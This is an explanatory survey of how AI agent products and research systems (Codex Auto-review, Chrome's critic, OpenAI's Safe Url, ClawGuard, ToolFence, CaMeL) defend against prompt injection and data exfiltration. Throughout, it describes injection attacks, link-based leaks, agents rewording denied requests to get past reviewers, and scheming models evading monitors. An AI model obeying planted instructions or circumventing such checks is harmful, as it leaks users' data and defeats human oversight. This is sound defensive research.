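The default review policy is public. Users and companies can rewrite parts of it, and a company's version takes precedence over a user's. OpenAI advises them to adjust the sandbox before changing the policy. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, a developer can add a folder to the workspace or allow a precise command, such as the one that runs the project's tests. A rule allowing every command that begins with "python" or "curl" (a program that transfers data over the network) would remove much of the sandbox boundary.

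### After a denial

The agent receives the reviewer's explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. For the branches, it could list candidates for deletion and let the user choose.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The limit matters because each reworded request gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If the reviewer wrongly approved one harmful request in ten, and each attempt were independent, an agent with three attempts would succeed about 27% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues also monitor for agents that try to game the reviewer.

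A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review checks the retry with the user's approval as context, but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Such denials resemble Anthropic's hard denials.

### Ten thousand actions inside OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the division of work with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

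| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The sandbox handled almost 93% of the actions without a reviewer. The other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval, but only three did under Auto-review. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, which is consistent with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200.

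The sandbox also limits the number of unnecessary blocks. The reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it checked. At that rate, it would have denied about 97 instead of seven if it had checked all 10,000. The real number would probably be lower, because actions inside the sandbox tend to be more routine, but each action would still need a model call.

These proportions depend on how a company sets up the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it adds developers' usual project folders to the workspace, allows network traffic to expected destinations and lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox. It also forbids full-access mode. A company with a tighter sandbox would send more requests to the reviewer.

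The snapshot doesn't show how many of the decisions were correct. Some of the 713 approvals may have been harmful, and some of the seven denials may have been unnecessary.

### The April 2026 evaluations

To measure usefulness, Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on requests from March 2026 that OpenAI's staff had approved. It approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% isn't the false positive rate, because people sometimes approve actions they should refuse.

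Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure safety, so they mostly used synthetic ones. The table gives the share that Auto-review caught.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, three selected categories | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The overeager actions included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and operations that can't be undone. The reviewer allowed almost one in ten.

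The 99.3% figure for prompt injection covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The 90.2% figure appears only in a footnote and adds other categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

That explanation is plausible, since an injected instruction to delete a temporary file does little damage. But "often" means the researchers didn't agree in some cases, and OpenAI doesn't say how many. Recall on the added categories must also be well below 90.2% to pull the total down that far. If those categories made up half of the cases, recall on them would be about 81%. Irreversible deletion is one of the harms Auto-review is supposed to stop, so 90.2% is the more useful figure for a developer worried about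 losing data.

The MonitoringBench test counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. This standard is easier to meet than blocking a particular harmful action, because the rejected action could be harmless or come after the damage.

All these results measure the reviewer's accuracy on actions it reads. They don't include harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox, so the share of all harmful actions that Codex lets through could be higher.

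### What the reviewer misses

An agent can do considerable damage inside the workspace, such as overwriting a day's uncommitted work or adding a fault to code that the developer later runs elsewhere. The read-only `.git` folder protects only the versions that the developer has already committed. Like Codex, Claude Code's auto mode allows edits to project files without review. Codex also runs shell commands inside the sandbox without review, but the sandbox prevents them from reaching the network or changing files elsewhere.

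The reviewer can also misjudge a request it does see. During red-teaming, in which people and AI systems attacked Auto-review to find weaknesses, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where it could be misled into approving commands. They are fixing these cases but don't expect a system of this kind to give deterministic guarantees.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn against using Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goals. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do harm inside the sandbox. They recommend other methods against scheming, including monitoring the agent's hidden reasoning, which the reviewer doesn't read. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines the sandbox and Auto-review with separate agent identities and records of what the agents do.

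### Changes since April

The reviewer's model can be changed without changing the design. At launch it was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, and OpenAI's tests showed that stronger models were better at recognising risk and the user's intent. Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, notes that the model name in the source code changed from "gpt-5.4" to "codex-auto-review" on 16 April, and interprets this as a move to a specialised model. But OpenAI still named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer's model two weeks later, so the new name may at first have referred to the same model.

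Codex 0.146.1 introduced "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models" on 5 August, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of Codex. The April evaluations, to which OpenAI's documentation refers readers for results, also predate this change.

Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists further changes in November. Version 0.167.0 added documentation for rules that require fresh human approval for chosen commands. A company can use these rules to keep its most sensitive decisions with a person. Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, changed how the reviewer reuses its earlier history. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), published the same day, describes how Codex enforces its file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

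Version 0.170.0 also fixed a fault that could make permission updates and child threads (separate tasks that an agent starts) lose existing sandbox restrictions. Such a fault can weaken both the sandbox and the review, because an action that the sandbox no longer blocks may never trigger a review.

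## Chrome and ChatGPT: checking a browsing agent's actions and links

Codex runs most commands with the network switched off, but a browsing agent has to visit websites, often ones where the user is already signed in. For Chrome, Google uses a second model to review each action and limits which sites the agent may use. OpenAI's best-documented defence for ChatGPT is narrower. It checks whether a web address could contain the user's private data.

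### The User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent, auto browse, opens sites, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Google launched it on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) had set out the security design about seven weeks earlier.

One Gemini model, the planner, reads the pages and proposes the next action. Google has trained it on known attacks, but Parker regards any model that reads untrusted pages as inherently vulnerable to injection. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives metadata about the action but no raw web content, and it can only approve or reject the action. After a rejection, the planner receives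 feedback and makes a new plan. If the rejections continue, the planner can hand control back to the user.

Suppose a user asks Chrome to put a T-shirt in a shopping cart, and a review on the product page contains an instruction to open the user's webmail. If the planner follows the instruction, the critic receives a proposal to visit a mail site, which it should veto because the visit is unrelated to the user's request. The critic never receives the text of the review, so persuasive wording there can't influence its decision.

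Claude Code's classifier works without tool results for the same reason, but a click can be harder to judge than a shell command. A button labelled "Continue" might confirm a shirt size or start a subscription, and the critic doesn't read the page that shows which. Google hasn't published a list of what the metadata contains, but if it includes button labels, it includes some text that the site's owner wrote. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly". That limit is sensible because a hijacked planner still chooses the actions that the critic judges.

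### Origin sets

Browsers already keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script on a page from one origin can't read data from a page with a different origin, so a malicious site in one tab can't read a bank account page open in another.

An agent can weaken this protection even without an attacker, because it can read both pages and carry text between them. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that displays a second site in an embedded frame. The user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box on that page. The agent summarises everything visible, including the frame, so the outer site receives data that the same-origin policy would have kept from it.

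In January 2026 the security company behind Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) made the extension of the same-origin policy to AI agents its main recommendation to developers. Chrome's design does this with origin sets. For each task, a gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant, and sorts them into two sets:

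- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may read.
- Read-writable origins, where it may also click and type.

If a user wanted to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. Chrome would not show the model frames from any other origin, such as advertisements. Before the planner could visit a new site, a variant of the critic would judge whether the site was relevant. The same check applies when a page, rather than the planner, sends the browser to a new site.

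This limits the damage from a hijacked planner, which can't send the user's data to a site outside the writable set. But an origin usually covers a whole website. If the attacker is a seller on the marketplace where the user is shopping, the form for messaging the attacker has the same origin as the shopping cart. Only the critic or a confirmation could then stop the agent from sending private data through that form.

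Origin sets also don't control which data moves between two permitted sites. If a task needs both a mailbox and a shop, the agent could copy any email it has read into the shop's forms. SOPGuard, a defence that Wang and colleagues propose, labels each piece of data with its origin and applies the same label to anything the agent writes from it. When the agent tries to enter that data on a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. On the researchers' own benchmark, it cut the violation rate to zero and added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time. However, they don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approved it, even if the user clicked without reading.

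Parker reports that Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, independently tested seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. Consistent with Parker's account, they found that Gemini in Chrome read embedded frames from other origins, as did Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser. In August, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, again described limits on the agent's origins as a core part of Chrome's security but didn't mention whether Google had added the read-only set.

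### When the user has to confirm

Some actions need the user's approval even if the critic accepts them. Chrome asks before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. It also asks before signing in to a site with a password saved in Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the saved passwords.

The agent should also stop before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential steps, then either ask permission or leave the last click to the user. Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", because there is no complete list of consequential buttons and a model has to recognise them. The model could therefore miss an unusual checkout page, whereas a check against a list would catch any bank on it.

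*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) recommends showing approval requests in the browser's own interface, where a web page can't imitate or hide them. Its design also ties each approval to one exact action and rechecks that action just before it runs, so the page can't substitute a different one after the user agrees.

Confirmations can also cause approval fatigue, the problem that led Anthropic to build auto mode. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research in which people failed to notice security warnings or act on them. Chrome probably shows fewer prompts than a coding tool that requires approval for every command, which should help, but Google hasn't published how often users approve something harmful.

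### What Google has published about errors

Google has published no error rates for the critic. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a miss rate, false positive rate or attack success rate for auto browse as a whole. Google measures attack success internally with an automated system that generates malicious websites, starting from attacks written by security researchers. Developers use the results to judge each change to the defences. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

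The closest thing to an outside test is a simple experiment by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who asked each agent to follow a web page's instructions. Gemini in Chrome refused, while Atlas in agent mode complied. On Atlas, they also completed an attack in which one origin stole data from another. They attributed Chrome's refusal to the model's training, so it is almost no evidence about the critic, and they thought a better-written injection might succeed. They recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now.

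In its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google warns that the agent could post private information from a user's emails on a public website, or send the emails to an outside service without the user knowing.

### How a web address carries data

A web address can contain data as well as the name of a site. When someone searches a shop for red shoes, the address of the results page often contains those words, and the shop's server typically records every address that browsers request. An attacker can exploit this by getting an agent to add private information to an address on the attacker's site and then open it. The attacker's server then logs the information, whether or not the page loads.

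OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a leak may leave no sign in the chat for the user to notice, because an assistant can request a web address in the background to display an image or preview a link.

A list of trusted sites doesn't solve this. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to the attacker's. The security company Tenable (2025) found this fault in an earlier version of ChatGPT's link check, which always accepted addresses at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, even though Bing's links forward visitors to other websites. A strict list also causes false alarms on the many legitimate sites that aren't on it, and OpenAI worries that people will learn to ignore warnings if they see them often.

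### OpenAI's link check, step by step

OpenAI's check, Safe Url, relies on the fact that an address already published on the open web is unlikely to contain information from one user's conversation. It doesn't judge whether a site is reputable or an instruction is malicious.

1. OpenAI's web crawler visits public pages and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts.
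2. When the agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent may load the page or image.
4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and explains that it may contain information from the conversation.

An address that the user types also counts as safe for the rest of the chat, as far as the security researcher Johann Rehberger understands the system. He discusses OpenAI's technical paper on the check in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, published on Embrace The Red.

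This exception is useful because the check will tend to fail on private links. A crawler shouldn't find the address of an order receipt or a document shared with one colleague, so the check would treat these much like an address an attacker had filled with stolen data. The user then has to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes showing the user the information that would be sent, which is easier to judge than a long string of characters.

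When Chrome's planner writes an address itself, a similar rule allows only known, public addresses. Both products enforce this part of the defence with ordinary, deterministic code.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The check covers only data inside a URL that the agent fetches. OpenAI states that the check doesn't make the page's content trustworthy or stop harmful instructions on the page from reaching the agent. It also can't determine whether the agent should type the user's home address into a form on a public page.

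An agent can leak information even by opening a public address, because its choice of address can convey a message. Rehberger described a version of this in 2023, with a separate public page for each letter, and notes that OpenAI also acknowledges this kind of leak in its paper. It is slower than putting a whole message into one address. Rehberger suggests slowing it further by storing pages for a few minutes, or by preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in one session.

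An agent's choices can reveal private facts about its user even without a planted instruction. *AgentTell* (2026) tests this with 100 browsing tasks in which a site tries to infer something about the user from the agent's actions. For example, if an agent that knows about a user's allergy always picks the nut-free menu, the restaurant's site can guess why. The web address is public and the action serves the user's request, so neither checking the link nor comparing the action with the task would detect the leak.

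The check also protects only the products that use it, and its first version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. Rehberger reported the original leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and Embrace The Red dates the first version of the check to December 2023. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. By March 2026, the company was applying it to pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

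Under a comparable rule, the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude accepts only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned (Willison, 2026). A researcher, Ayush Paul, found that it also followed links inside pages it had fetched, so an attacker could get an address accepted by putting it on a page. Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had closed the gap by removing the tool's ability to follow those links.

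### OpenAI's objection to "AI firewalling"

In March 2026, OpenAI argued against relying on a common defence it calls "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary classifies outside input as ordinary text or a malicious injection. OpenAI said this seldom catches well-developed attacks, because they resemble the tricks con artists use on people. Recognising such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, it said, "and often without necessary context".

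OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with a short list of tasks. It also says that the reader's assistant has permission to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about the new employee process. That request helps the attacker by encouraging the agent to follow up everything it finds, but people do ask for research in this way. Nothing in the email resembles the stock phrases that classifiers such as PromptGuard look for. To reject it, a filter would need to have information showing that the company has no such compliance system.

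OpenAI gives no figures for how often filters fail, but the results of harder attacks on PromptArmor and DataFilter support the argument. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) tested social media comments planted to bias an agent's later answers. Injection filters had more trouble with comments that contained no instruction than with those that did.

Filters also flag harmless text by mistake. *Prompt-injection probes* are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect injected text. In earlier tests, they separated injected from clean text very well, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that they had partly learned where injected text tends to appear and how long it is. In its tests, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless text that shared these features.

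The objection is weaker against a filter that reads the user's request along with the incoming text. The Sanitizer and DataFilter both do this, so they have some of the context that OpenAI considers missing, but they still can't tell from a request to research emails which emails are honest.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's alternative uses source-sink analysis from conventional security, in which an attack needs both a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. For the invoice agent, the stranger's email is the source and the email tool is the sink. A defender who controls the sink doesn't need to recognise every malicious email.

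OpenAI compares the agent to an employee who handles refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employee will sometimes believe them, so the employer limits how much the employee can refund. The limit works however convincing the lie is. Similarly, Safe Url still applies after an attacker has persuaded ChatGPT to leak something. OpenAI reports that the model's training makes it refuse in most cases and that Safe Url handles the rare cases where it doesn't, but gives no numbers for either.

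Lockdown Mode goes further and removes sinks altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people with sensitive data. With it on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an attacker's server. The setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode. In a June 2026 post, Willison approved of the design and linked it to the "lethal trifecta", Willison's name for a system that combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

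Connected apps are harder to handle because the same app can be both a source and a sink. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, advises company administrators that reading from a trusted app can expose sensitive data but is less likely to send it anywhere. Writing to an app is riskier, particularly if outsiders might see the result. The page doesn't rule out exfiltration, and planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

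### How far the objection reaches

OpenAI's objection concerns filters on incoming text. A check on outgoing actions can instead compare each action with the user's request. In the restructuring email example, the user asked for research on some emails, and nothing in that request suggests they authorised sending an employee's home address to an outside system. The check doesn't need to establish whether the compliance system exists. Chrome's critic makes this kind of comparison, as does Auto-review, which OpenAI introduced for Codex the following month.

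*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tests how much it helps to check the action instead of the text. In one scenario, the user asks a browser agent to read a page about exporting billing data and summarise the next steps. According to a two-sentence note on the page, the work is blocked until someone clears an access review. The agent follows the link and approves a third party's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and a note gives the address that will receive the account's billing events.

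Hossen compared two defences: an instruction in the agent's prompt that only the user's task can authorise an approval, and a gate on the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the gate gets a list of what the task authorises, such as access for a named client to a named account, and it rejects everything else.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Authorised actions completed |
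|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gate on the action | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The instruction was tested only on the access scenario with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, where all ten undefended attacks had succeeded. With the gate, the agents were fooled as easily as before. They sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, but the service refused it every time.

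These results show that a check can work without recognising the injection. However, Hossen either wrote the list of authorised actions by hand or extracted it with patterns made for the test's own task wordings, so the test measures enforcement once the user's permission is known. Chrome's critic, like Claude Code's classifier, has the harder task of inferring that permission from whatever the user types.

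The gate avoids this difficulty by never treating a vague request as permission. When the user delegates "any pending setup tasks", the gate blocks the attacker's address. It would also block a legitimate address until the user repeated the request with that address included. Every address in the test's setup guides belonged to the attacker, so the test couldn't measure how often this would annoy real users.

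The problem of detecting lies also comes up again when a permitted action depends on a fact from an untrusted page. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains a false account number, the payment matches the request. To stop it, an outgoing check would need the supplier's real account number, which the user's request doesn't contain. A saved list of payees would help, as would a confirmation prompt that shows the account number.

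An attacker can also influence the user through the agent's report, which checks on the agent's actions don't cover. The gate stopped all 53 attacks in the access scenario, but in 49 of them the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the access themselves, and the gate could not block it. Hossen recommends that the software report the service's refusal directly to the user and treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page.

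## ClawGuard and ToolFence: enforcing rules drawn from the user's task

Hossen's gate stopped every attack because it had a list of what the user had authorised, but Hossen had prepared that list for the test. ClawGuard and ToolFence have a language model write such a list for each task, before the agent reads a stranger's email or web page. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against it. Most of the judgement about what the user wants therefore happens before text in a tool result can influence it. But if the model misreads the task, the code will enforce the wrong rules.

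### How ClawGuard derives and applies its rules

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built ClawGuard for OpenClaw, an agent framework that runs on the user's own machine. In their example, a user asks the agent to summarise a blog's three latest posts and save the summary in a reports folder.

Before the first tool call, a model reads the request and writes rules for network addresses, files, and tools or commands. It is instructed to permit only what the task needs. In this example, it permits the blog's address, the reports folder, and the tools that fetch pages and read and write files, but forbids shell commands. The user can edit these rules before they take effect. The organisation running the agent also sets base rules, such as a ban on opening stored login keys, which neither the model nor the user can override.

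ClawGuard then has four components:

- The content sanitizer is a pattern-based secret scanner. It replaces what it finds with placeholders, both in a call's arguments and in the tool result.
- The rule evaluator compares the tool or command, the file paths and the network destinations with the rules. One forbidden item blocks the call, and an item that no rule mentions makes the call ambiguous. Commands that seem to be disguised, for example by an unusual encoding, also count as ambiguous.
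- The skill inspector checks skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. A language model reads each skill before its first use and accepts or rejects it. The verdict stands until the skill's content changes.
- The approval mechanism pauses the agent and asks the user about an ambiguous call. If the user doesn't answer in time, the call doesn't run.

In the example, the third blog post contains an instruction to send the user's login key to an outside server. The agent obeys and proposes a shell command. The rule evaluator blocks the command because the task rules forbid shell commands and the base rules forbid access to the key. The agent then saves the summary as the user asked.

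If the model had wrongly permitted shell commands, the base rule would still have protected the key. But an organisation can't list every file worth protecting, so protection for most files depends on the task rules or on the user's answer to an approval request.

### What ClawGuard stopped and what it missed

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the attacks came through web pages, emails and files, as in AgentDojo, the success rate against undefended agents was already low, at most 6.2%. ClawGuard lowered it to less than 1%.

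Attacks hidden in skills or in the tools that MCP servers offer were much more effective. An agent normally treats a skill or a tool's description as guidance on how to work, so an extra instruction there stands out less. The table gives the average attack success rate across the five models. Task Shield, an older defence, has a model judge whether each action contributes to the user's task.

| Benchmark | No defence | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
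|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (skills) | 34.3% | 24.8% | 8.3% |
| MCPTox (tool descriptions) | 37.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| MCP Security Bench | 23.4% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

During these tests, the researchers automatically refused every request for approval. Real users would probably approve some harmful calls, so the attack success rate in practice could be higher. With every request refused, the agents kept 87.4% of their usual success on harmless tasks. The drop was largest on web tasks, where they kept 78.5%, compared with 94.9% on coding tasks. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised the overall figure to 95.1%, but there is no attack success rate for that setting.

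ClawGuard increased token use by about 5%. Zhao and colleagues report no figure for delay. They took all their attacks from public benchmarks, so the results don't show how ClawGuard would do against an adaptive attack.

They describe six attacks on SkillInject that still worked. One made a website-review skill give high scores to sites about sustainable energy. Another told a document-editing skill to delete paragraphs containing words such as "climate" and "diversity". These attacks don't need a forbidden file or address, because the harm is in what the agent writes. Only the skill inspector could have stopped them, and it had accepted the skills.

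The rules also depend on the model that writes them. Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on suspicious skills from a public repository. With the weakest model, it raised the share of data-theft attempts that failed from 41% to only 67%. They attribute the attacks that still succeeded mainly to weaker models, which sometimes treated a skill's malicious behaviour as part of the user's task.

### The right tool with the wrong recipient

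ClawGuard's rules cover tools, files and network addresses, but not who receives a payment. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) concentrate on this gap, which they call within-tool hijacking. The attacker changes one of the tool's arguments without changing which tool the agent chooses.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. A tool result contains planted text, and the agent proposes to pay Mallory, a stock name for an attacker:

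- The user wanted `send_money(BillPay, 100)`.
- The agent proposes `send_money(Mallory, 100)`.

A list of permitted tools allows both calls, and a limit on the amount wouldn't help either. ToolFence handles the payment as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model receives the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. It writes a capability, or narrow permission, for each action the request needs. Here, the capability covers one payment of $100 to BillPay.
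2. The capability states where each argument has to come from. An *attested* value must match the user's request or a trusted record. A *derived* value must come from the output of a named tool, such as the one that reads a bill. The agent can choose a *free* value itself, but only for arguments that aren't sensitive.
3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code looks for a capability that covers it and checks every sensitive value. It also checks that the task has reached the right stage and that the capability has uses left. The payment to Mallory fails because the recipient doesn't match.
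4. For the payment to BillPay, the code reserves the capability's only use before the money moves. A second, identical payment would therefore fail.
5. If no capability covers a call, the call doesn't run, but the code can refer it to a reviewer, which is another isolated model. If the reviewer decides that the user's request requires this kind of call, the code adds a capability. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the code checks it as before.

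Li and colleagues represent these permissions as tokens in a Petri net, a type of diagram that shows which steps a process can take next. Tool results can supply values but cannot create tokens.

The reviewer is needed because the first model can't predict every step. For example, an agent asked to reply to an email with a certain file may first have to search a cloud drive. The reviewer's published prompt describes where each argument must come from but omits its value, so an attacker's account number can't influence the reviewer. The code compares the number afterwards.

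In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, removing the reviewer cut utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8% and hardly changed the attack success rate. Removing the checks on arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Li and colleagues also tried a model that judged every call individually, as most of the semantic firewalls described so far do. Writing the rules first, as ToolFence does, was slightly more secure and saved time. The model judging each call let through 7.0% of attacks and made tasks take 3.6 times as long as with no defence, compared with 5.1% and 1.8 times for ToolFence.

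### ToolFence's results and its mistakes

Li and colleagues used four models and four benchmarks. The table shows attack success rates with Qwen3-max as the agent.

| Benchmark | No defence | PromptArmor | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 22.4% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 40.2% | 24.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 60.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

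ToolFence's benign utility on AgentDojo was 64.3%, only two points below the undefended agent's. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

AgentLAB is the hardest test because it spreads the attack over several records, such as search results, emails and calendar entries. The harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task by the time the agent reaches it. Some attacks succeeded because the reviewer granted a permission that was too broad. The attack texts were fixed in advance and written against a different model, so the 29.4% figure doesn't measure adaptive attacks. An attacker who wrote records to mislead the reviewer might succeed more often.

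ToolFence also can't stop the payment of a bill that contains a false account number. It can require the number to come from the bill the user named, but the false number meets that requirement.

Li and colleagues found a similar failure when they tested the checks on 285 unauthorised proposals. With all the checks on, the code accepted five, all from one AgentDojo banking task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as the new landlord's. Checking where the number came from could not have caught this, because the user is the most trusted source.

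### A model that audits each call, and a place to put the check

*AgentVisor* doesn't write any rules in advance. Its checker asks three questions about each call:

- Is this tool suitable for the assistant's role?
- Does the purpose of the call follow from the user's request and the earlier steps?
- Do the arguments match the people, amounts and limits the user specified?

The last question would cover the payment to Mallory. ToolFence makes that comparison in code, while *AgentVisor* leaves it to a model. The model can match "the electric company" to BillPay, but it can also be wrong. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate of the most effective attack on AgentDojo fell from 45.1% to 0.7%, and benign utility stayed at 85%. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long. When the developers removed the question about arguments, attack success on injected content rose to 8.9%.

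After a rejection, the agent's corrected call runs without another check, so a hijacked agent that proposed the same payment again would succeed. In the developers' test, extra rounds of checking left the attack success rate at 1.7%, so this gap seldom mattered for the attacks they used. They also tried an adaptive attack with instructions to ignore the security check, which never succeeded. This test is weak because the checker never receives the text that would contain those instructions. A stronger attack would make the harmful call itself look reasonable.

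Each of these checks needs a place in existing software where it can stop a call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) intercepts calls in the library that an agent's program uses to communicate with its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library holds the call and sends it to a separate server. The server allows it, blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer, and records the decision in a signed log that reveals later tampering. A developer needs to add only two lines of code to the agent. AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks, but it can't check calls that bypass the library.

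The checks consist of 22 patterns and a set of fixed policies, and they don't use the user's request. They blocked all 48 attacks in a collection of known techniques, but also six of 500 harmless calls, all database queries that contained an ordinary "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. A payment to Mallory contains no suspicious pattern, so the checks wouldn't catch it. Yuan and colleagues don't supply a semantic firewall, though their system would be a good place to install one.

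### CaMeL: a program that untrusted text can't change

ToolFence's agent still both reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits these jobs between two models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program for the whole task, which an interpreter runs. The quarantined model extracts information from emails and web pages, but it can't call tools that act on the outside world.

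For the invoice agent, the program would search the mailbox, have the quarantined model summarise each message, and show the user the result. The stranger's instruction could make the summary misleading, but it couldn't make the agent forward the invoices, because the program has no step that sends email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a new branch. The guarantee assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which may explain why some MCPTox attacks succeeded against CaMeL in the ToolFence test.

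Control-flow integrity alone doesn't protect the arguments of a tool call. If the program pays whatever account number the quarantined model finds in a bill, an attacker can still choose the number. CaMeL therefore also tracks data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that uses these labels to allow or deny the call. A policy might block an email that would send private data to someone who isn't permitted to read it.

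Someone has to write these policies before knowing what users will ask for. A policy that lets only the user supply account numbers would stop the false bill, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills. Accepting numbers from bills would let the agent pay both genuine and false ones. In CaMeL, the policy's author makes the judgement that ToolFence leaves to a model. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program without access to any results.

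CaMeL has a high cost in completed tasks:

- In the ToolFence test with Qwen3-max, benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. The average time rose to 81.7 seconds, almost 13 times the time without a defence.
- Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. Success fell by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs used no data policies.
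- Turning the policies on halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*.
- On newly written attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90%. The sample seems to be small, since every rate is a multiple of 2.5%.

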